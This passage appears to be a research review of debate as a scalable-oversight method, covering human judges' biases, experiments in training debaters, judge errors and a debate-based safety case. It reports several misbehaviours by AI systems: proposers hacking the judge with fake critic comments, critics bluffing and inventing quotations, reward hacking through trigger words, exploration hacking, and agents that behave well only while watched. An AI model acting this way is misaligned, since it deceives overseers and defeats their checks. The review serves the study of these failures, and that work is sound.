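*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can change verdicts when the evidence stays the same. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as a tendency to mistake length or technical language for quality. They rewrote each side's speeches equally often.

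The rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The title overstates the result. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six language models toward the rewritten side and moved none away, so they selected debates that were likely to sway a judge. More importantly, they left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent was still answering the original argument and could not tell the judge that the new one was padded or illogical. The experiment therefore showed that style can sway people who read a debate, but not that it still does so when the opponent can respond.

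Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every version of a story, so two stories may have been harder than the others.

### Deferring to the model

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Liu and colleagues left it out because it is hard to create by editing a text. The bias could matter a great deal in oversight, since a judge who knows which answer a capable model gave has a reason to believe that answer before any debate begins.

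Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that a language model was right most of the time but not always. The model was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then talked to the model and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. After the conversation, people were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it made people less deferential. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for the others. People who had read the arguments were also more accurate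 on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, again no better than accepting the model's answer. Their research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

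Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The participants as a group may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

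### Correcting a biased judge

Neither of Recchia and colleagues' experiments tested a debate with rebuttals. The closest they came was providing arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong, and that is when an overseer most needs help. This fits the evidence from the COVID-19 experiment and the October 2026 study that an opponent makes people harder to mislead. Experimenters could test whether an opponent also protects people from rhetoric by repeating Liu and colleagues' study and letting the other side answer the rewritten speeches.

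There is less evidence that training judges helps. In Liu and colleagues' study, only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used manipulative rhetoric. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Teaching judges to recognize such rhetoric might therefore help, but people may also be quicker to call a side manipulative once they have voted against it. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, workers improved by about four points with practice, whether or not they saw arguments. Paying for good work may not be enough either. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, telling half of the participants about a possible bonus had no significant effect.

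Michael and colleagues gave their judges the right answer after every debate, and half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. Many of the judges were experienced debaters, though, so the feedback may not explain their accuracy.

Changing the rules of debate would prevent some judging mistakes. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. Requiring one more round would prevent that. Randomizing the speaking order would help with human judges, as it does with models. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists like those proposed for courts, or directing them to particular kinds of evidence. In their study, participants who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other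 explanations. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would produce the same improvement.

Hiding which answer the model prefers is a more direct remedy for confirmation bias. This is easy when two copies of a model defend assigned sides and the judge sees both answers on equal terms. It is harder when a proposer debates a critic, because the judge knows which answer the proposer gave and may trust it before the critic responds.

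## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts teaches them to give correct answers and sound objections when the judge favors those. It also teaches them to exploit any weakness in the judge, such as a tendency to trust the proposer too readily or give way to an emphatic critic. Most debate experiments used models that were not trained to debate, so they cannot show which effect is stronger. A few research groups have now trained models to debate.

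### One training step

In the proposer-critic form of debate, a training step begins with a batch of questions. The model reads each question with the proposer's instructions, reasons privately and writes a solution. The same model then reads the question and solution with the critic's instructions and writes a critique. The judge sees the solution and critique, but not the private reasoning, and decides whether to accept the solution. Because a single verdict from a language model is noisy, Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from their judge in their 2026 training runs at Google DeepMind. If six of the eight favored the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

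The training algorithm then compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four critiques of one solution, and the judge gives the solution eight, six, six and four of its eight votes after reading them. The critiques earn 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, an average of 0.25. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the last critique more likely and the first less likely. It compares several solutions to one question in the same way. It applies both sets of adjustments to the same model, which then produces the next batch of debates. In a project on competition mathematics from July 2026, each step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

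Since only the proposer's first answer matters after training, Kenton and colleagues mostly do not mind if the critic lies, as long as the answers improve. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The main measure of success is how often the proposer is right, whereas experiments without training usually measure how often the judge is right.

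### Early experiments with assigned sides

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, and its reward was the margin by which the judge favored its side. The debaters became more convincing, but this did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy did rise from 73.1% to 77.7%, but probably because the researchers were also training it on correct answers. A comparison judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the main judge had learned something about assessing arguments.

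In early results from NYU's Alignment Research Group, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. But judges were also more accurate with more skilled consultants when they heard one consultant for each answer, so debate itself might not have been the cause.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training debaters. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on the verdicts of a GPT-4 Turbo judge that had been trained on human judgments. The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge was right four percentage points more often when trained debaters argued. Training consultants with assigned sides produced no similar trend in judge accuracy.

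The two kinds of training also produced different habits. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained consultants became repetitive, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. When Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a new judge, the debaters' win rates correlated almost perfectly with those under the original judge (0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, so some of what they had learned worked only on the original judge.

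Across all stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% when they could compare consultants' speeches for both answers, and 77% after debates. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides, and rebuttals added little. Because these experiments assigned models their sides, they could not show whether training improves a model's own answers.

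### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported on debate training in which the proposer chose its own answer. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run.

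The researchers compared four kinds of run:

- Without a critic, the judge read the solution alone and decided whether the final answer was right.
- In a two-turn debate, a critic responded to the solution before the judge decided.
- In a three-turn debate, the proposer could also reply to the critique.
- In the ground-truth run, software checked the final answer against the known one and no judge took part. This run estimates how much the model could learn from these problems with accurate rewards.

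To see whether the players were fooling the judge, the researchers tracked how well its verdicts matched the known answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of incorrect ones it rejects, FP the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

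Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so the proposer wins 72% of the time and the MCC is 0.61. Later, the proposer has learned to make wrong solutions look right, and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. The proposer wins 93% of the time but is no better at mathematics, and the MCC has fallen to 0.33. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject right solutions, so it can reveal judge hacking by either player.

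Without a critic, the proposer learned to hack the judge by adding comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The MCC fell steadily, and answer accuracy declined after an early peak.

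With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same hacking behavior. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, but this rarely won a majority of the votes.

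When two players improve equally fast, their win rates stay steady even if both are learning a lot. The researchers therefore matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer at about 40%, when accuracy also leveled off. The researchers saw no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies that beat one another.

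### How much of the gap debate closed

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with training on ground truth. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the first and last of these figures that debate covered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, but the gap was small, so the gain was about two problems in every hundred. The small gap also makes the percentage sensitive to error. It would fall to 24% if debate's true peak were one point lower, and to 37% if the ground-truth peak, which comes from a single run, were one point higher.

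A developer without the known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, but stopping at the wrong moment reduced accuracy much less with debate. Kenton and colleagues consider this result more useful than the comparison of peaks.

Some of this stability may have come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly may take longer to find a way to hack the judge. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would help show how much the critic contributed. However, slower learning does not readily explain the higher peak.

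Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent models from learning to cheat, as well as from giving wrong answers. A coding model rewarded for tampering with the tests of its own work might become more willing to cheat in general. If a critic exposed the tampering, training would not reinforce it. Their experiment did not measure whether debate had this effect, since it scored only final answers to mathematics problems.

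### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge apparently treated length as a sign of quality. When the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so training no longer favors right ones.

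The critic has an advantage in this game because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that survives any attack. Limiting the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words was enough to balance the game, and runs with different limits reached similar peaks. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive, with more emphatic language and formatting, and it occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

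A limit of 150 words is enough to point out a wrong sum, but it may be too short to explain a subtle error to a judge who does not know the subject. Overseers most need a critic's help with that kind of error. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and want to find other ways to balance the game.

Telling the critic to be honest did not help. It was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions and to object only to errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Critics instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

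Two ways of helping the judge without a critic also failed. Having it compare two solutions led to faster hacking, because it chose between them for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and did not stop the hacking.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. Hacking was then fastest without a critic, slower in two-turn debates and slowest in three-turn debates, which add a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of two-turn debates with the normal judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, because a single critique was already enough to maintain that judge's performance.

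This is some of the best evidence that longer debates can help a weak judge, but the arguments were poor. The critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The weakened judge was easily swayed in two-turn debates. When a third turn was added, the proposer responded with its own accusations and emphatic formatting, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Software that checks quotations, as in the hidden-text tests, would catch the invented ones.

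In another set of runs, the proposer was told to give a wrong final answer. At first it was much less accurate than a proposer with normal instructions, and it sometimes revealed its aim by mentioning the instruction. After training, its peak accuracy was similar to that of the normal proposer, whether or not it faced a critic. It had learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

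When the critic also had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level, though the judge's MCC was lower than with ordinary instructions. So the reward corrected the proposer's dishonesty but not the critic's, because inventing errors was still a good way for the critic to win.

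Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a goal a model learned in training may be much harder to remove than an instruction. Debate also assumes both players are trying to win, so they propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to cooperate in fooling the judge.

### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

The critic may have plateaued early because it couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained critics separately with the known answers, using solutions from a fixed proposer. They rewarded one critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant supporting right solutions as well as refuting wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

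The model could therefore learn to recognize wrong solutions, but had trouble learning to convince the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too noisy to learn from. In either case, better critics alone would not be enough. This is worrying for debate because ordinary training never rewards the critic for supporting a right solution, and finding the judge's blind spots appears to be easier than convincing it of the truth.

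The rules of this experiment made persuasion harder than in some other forms of debate, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Showing that one step fails does not prove the answer wrong, since a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. The judge may then have to work out the answer on its own, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

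### A critic that fooled the judge

The July 2026 project tried a similar game with a less encouraging result. Its researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on problems from a standard competition mathematics dataset, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate. With one run reported for each kind of training, debate finished between training without a critic and training on ground truth, as the researchers had hoped.

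But after about 50 steps of training on four-turn debates, the judge was much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and attack in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge's errors also increased, though more slowly, in a run that used the debaters' starting model as the judge.

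Answers could improve while the judge got worse because the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions, not from their average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but later, as the critic attacks harder, accepts only 20% and 5%. Most right solutions now lose, but they still win four times as often as wrong ones, so the proposer keeps learning to produce them. That learning would stop if the critic drove both acceptance rates to zero.

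The table compares the two projects.

| | Google DeepMind | July 2026 project |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Critic's private reasoning | Any length | At most 768 tokens |
| Visible critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens (about 550 words) |
| Last speaker | Critic in two-turn debates, proposer in three-turn debates | Critic |
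| Proposer's accuracy | Rose and then held | Rose |
| Judge | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more right solutions |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to task difficulty. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly before training, and they think this is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can win most debates only by inventing errors. Tightly limiting private reasoning also makes real errors harder to find.

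The length of the critiques is probably at least as important. When Google DeepMind's researchers removed their word limit, their critic also overwhelmed the judge. The two projects therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, and accuracy might also have fallen in the July project if training had continued for longer. Having the last word cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main runs. Researchers would have to change one factor at a time to separate these causes.

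The July researchers suggested penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. *RLAC* (2025) describes a stricter rule for a related game. The critic names a specific test that it expects the answer to fail, such as an input that breaks a program, and an outside validator runs the test. The critic is rewarded only if the answer fails, so it gets nothing for general condemnation. But this rule needs a reliable validator, and most questions that overseers want to use debate for don't have one.

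### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, found in 2026 that an untrained critic may provide most of the benefit. The group imitated training without changing any model. For each of 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and Lean proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. To imitate training the proposer, the group chose the solution that the judge rated highest out of ten. To imitate training the critic, it chose the most damaging critique out of ten. Each question required about 52,500 responses, including 20 rebuttals to every critique, and cost about $500.

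On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them less accurate, even though the judge accepted more of them. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the drop in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critique made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Adding rebuttals helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques were useful mainly because averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques made it more informative. Picking the strongest critique added little except in programming debates with rebuttals.

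Stronger critiques did help on some programming problems, where they were more likely to include a counterexample. In one, someone moves at random around a network until they have visited every point, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves. The proposer's program used a formula that gives six moves for a center point with two neighbors. One critique also got six, so it found no fault with the formula there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique got four, and the judge rejected the program outright.

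Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a success. The program was wrong, but so was the calculation that convinced the judge. The correct average is five moves. The first move always reaches one neighbor and the second returns to the center. From there, each attempt has an even chance of reaching the other neighbor, and a failed attempt takes two moves, so the walker needs three more moves on average. The judge gave one-word verdicts without any reasoning, and a training run would still have rewarded the critique.

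Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than training without a critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment selected responses separately for each question. In real training, a proposer that learns a trick for defeating an unchanging critic on some questions can use it on all the others.

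Another Google DeepMind experiment suggests that such tricks spread easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, rewards from the judge carried over to new ones better than rewards for correct answers did, so convincing the judge was evidently a more general skill than solving the problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks of this kind and plans to compare the method with full training runs.

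A 2026 repeat of the 2018 image experiment found a similarly modest role for the opponent. The judge saw four of an image's 36 squares, chosen by a search procedure that had no weights to train. When a single player picked the squares and the judge could not adapt, the player's answers became less accurate as it searched harder for squares that would win. In debates, accuracy stayed about the same. But debate was at most 2.9% better than picking squares at random and combining the judge's opinions. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from manipulation but given it little new information.

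### Training on probabilities

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to play a version of prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. In this game, the estimator gives probabilities instead of looking for flaws. A stronger model decided whether subclaims were true. The estimator learned to match those verdicts, and the prover was rewarded for finding subclaims with bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

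Training was expected to improve the estimator's probabilities and teach the prover to exploit the remaining errors, but it did neither. The estimator's error kept fluctuating and its accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward stayed around or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%.

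Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favor honesty at equilibrium do not guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium. This is true, and the theorem for this protocol does not imply otherwise. But their experiment is weak evidence about the incentives themselves, because the prover's behavior hardly changed from the original model's. They describe the agents as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover had not learned to do this, since it barely changed and earned almost nothing.

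The setup also limited how much the models could learn. The debates were shallow, the models may have been too weak to break a claim into sensible subclaims, and training the largest one for 120 rounds took four days. Guan and Hou suggest first checking that the verdicts on subclaims are reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the prover against it. If training still failed, the incentives would be a more likely cause.

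## How reliable must each part be, and do models know when they are wrong?

Debaters and judges will make mistakes, so developers need to know how many mistakes, and what kinds, debate can tolerate. Random errors mostly slow training down, while a judge that consistently accepts a particular false claim trains debaters to make it.

### A simple model of error

As an illustration, suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument n levels deep. At each level, the honest debater has to challenge the subclaim that contains the flaw, and picks the wrong one with probability d. If these errors are independent, the debate reaches the flaw with probability (1 − d)^n.

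| Chance of a miss at each level | 3 levels | 10 levels | 30 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | about one in a billion |

A critic that is right 95% of the time at each level therefore fails in 40% of ten-level debates. The bottom row shows an obfuscated argument, where the critic can only guess.

A 40% failure rate does less harm in training than when someone relies on a single debate. If false answers survive 40% of debates and true answers survive 90%, true answers still earn more reward in training, but someone relying on a single debate would accept four in ten false answers. Repeating the debate helps if the critic misses flaws by chance, since three independent attempts would find a flaw 94% of the time, but not if the critic lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

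Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e. An honest debater that deserved to win every debate would win a fraction 1 − e and lose e, for a lead of 1 − 2e. That lead is 60 percentage points when e is 20% and 20 points when e is 40%. The honest debater keeps some advantage as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Errors by the debater and the judge compound. If the honest debater reaches the flaw 60% of the time and loses otherwise, it leads by 20 points with a perfect judge and by 12 with one that errs 20% of the time.

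### Random errors in training

Researchers have tested this arithmetic by training single models with faulty rewards, though not in debates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarized a faulty checker by the quantity

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

When both shares equal e, J is 1 − 2e, as in the model above. Their analysis predicts that a model still learns, but more slowly, when J is positive. It learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

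Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. In one set of runs, they took some groups of attempts at the same problem and inverted every reward in those groups. Inverting 20% of the groups left the final score within one point of the 89% reached with clean rewards. Inverting 30% lowered the score by about two points, and inverting 40% lowered it substantially. The confidence intervals allow for somewhat larger losses.

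Inverting the rewards of individual attempts did more damage, and a rate of only 10% lowered the best score by about four points. A debate judge reads each debate separately, so its random errors resemble these individual ones. Debate may therefore tolerate less noise than the more encouraging results suggest.

Averaging several verdicts reduces random error. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. But real judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Asking one judge eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debate training, reduces its random error but doesn't correct the mistakes it makes consistently.

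### Errors that models can learn to exploit

Two judges can have the same average accuracy even though one's errors are much more dangerous. Suppose one judge errs at random on 6% of debates, while another is 99% accurate on 95 topics out of 100 but always accepts a certain falsehood on each of the other five. Both are right 94% of the time. With the first judge, the honest debater's win rate is 88 points higher than the dishonest debater's on every topic. With the second, it is 98 points higher on 95 topics, but the honest debater loses every debate on the other five, so training teaches the debaters to lie about those five. Debaters that can choose their subclaims may also learn to steer other disputes toward these falsehoods.

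Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with built-in faults. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

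Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word. Its reasoning stayed mostly correct, but it soon received full reward whether or not its answer was right, and it stopped improving. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

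Whether training succeeds also depends partly on luck. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, empty answers could fool a model judge, and five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit them. In another study, a checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy later.

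Not every consistent error has such effects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied program tests that accepted some wrong programs because they were naturally incomplete. Training did not make wrong programs more common in any of the three model families studied. The tests still separated right from wrong on average, though the paper warns that averages are too coarse for checking a reward.

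None of these experiments had a critic. In a debate, a critic could redo the sum and show that the imitation code's output was false, so the judge's most dangerous errors are those that remain after the critic's best reply.

Debate also makes it more harmful for the judge to reject a correct solution. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. That is true for the proposer, but in a zero-sum debate, rejecting a correct solution also rewards the critic for a bad objection.

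### A safety case built on debate

In a safety case, developers use evidence to argue that people can safely rely on a system for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch what such an argument would need if developers relied on debate.

Its example is an AI research agent inside an AI company, which might sabotage its work by faking data or reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacenter. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

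- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays small during use, because the company keeps holding debates about the agent's actions and retraining it on the verdicts.
- In this setting, so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim depends on adequate exploration, because training can only reinforce behavior that the model tries. A model might avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not avoiding better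 strategies. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of exploration, and call this a major gap.

The second claim depends on obfuscated arguments not winning, which prover-estimator debate is meant to ensure for arguments that are stable under small errors. It also depends on good human input. Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to cancel out during training, which the experiments above mostly support, so they worry about systematic errors. People must not share too many biases, and the model that imitates their verdicts must not add its own. Researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but good judgment there may not carry over to questions without known answers. It is also unclear how low the systematic error rate has to be.

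Buhl and colleagues chose AI research partly because they expected people to have fewer systematic biases there than in some other fields. A year later, three of the four contributed to a more pessimistic paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It argues that research on making AI safe involves many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could then produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive.

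The online version, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a weakness. If five independent safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a problem, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they all rely on the same flawed method, they may all miss it once in ten cases. A judge who checks one test at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

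### Why high stakes need more

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per session with a 1% error rate, so it makes ten errors on average. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and the errors are independent, the agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of committing sabotage by accident in a session.

Errors may not be independent, though. An agent that made no errors in 39 sessions and 400 in the fortieth would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and rely on frequent retraining and resets to keep errors from accumulating. They also propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time.

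If a single bad action can cause a catastrophe, the same 1% error rate makes a catastrophe almost certain within a session. Keeping that risk below 1% per session would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Few debate experiments have enough questions to measure a rate that low, even when the right answers are known.

High stakes also undermine the third claim. Retraining can correct an agent after a mistake, but that is too late if the mistake is catastrophic. An agent might also behave well whenever it expects to be retrained and wait for a chance to do something irreversible. Debate about average behavior offers little protection against an agent that misbehaves only once.

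Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about proposed actions before the agent takes any of them. They think this might help keep the error rate down but would not by itself make rare errors tolerable. They also hope that developers can use early systems under tight restrictions, where single errors matter little, to do the research that more dangerous systems would require. They do not think the whole argument is strong with current techniques.

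### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to tolerate some systematic errors without knowing where they are. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human answers with any answers he likes on questions of his choice, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any errors within that limit.

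Bob's set could be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob after he has seen the question, much as in cross-examination, and asking the copy whether to reject each human answer. The organizers can test the copy on randomly drawn questions to check that it does not reject too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

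A bigger difficulty is that "a fraction of questions" depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters will not ask a normal mix. If debaters learn to end half their debates on questions from that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

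In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised the opposite problem, that Bob may have too much power. If there are a million possible questions, a 1% allowance lets him overrule 10,000 answers. Those could include every answer relevant to a narrow subject, such as one drug, so Alice might lose even when people judge that subject well. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε where the correct answers are unknown. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. He admitted that this would base the limit on competitiveness rather than safety.

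### What a debater can do with its doubts

If the rules allow it, a debater that knows it may be wrong can concede, decline to answer or ask a person for help. Each of these keeps a bad argument from reaching the judge, and asking for help directs scarce human time to the cases that need it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the instructions prohibited debaters from conceding or abandoning their side, so they could not act on any doubts they had.

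Rewards can set the point at which a model should abstain. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c and abstaining earns 0, a model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, when it is more than 90% sure. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often with either penalty.

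Calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the model is right, is not enough to identify which answers to withhold. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Another model, also right 80% of the time, might report 95% confidence on half of its answers and 65% on the rest, and be right at those rates. Withholding the less confident half would raise accuracy on the remaining answers to 95%.

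### An early attempt to measure uncertainty

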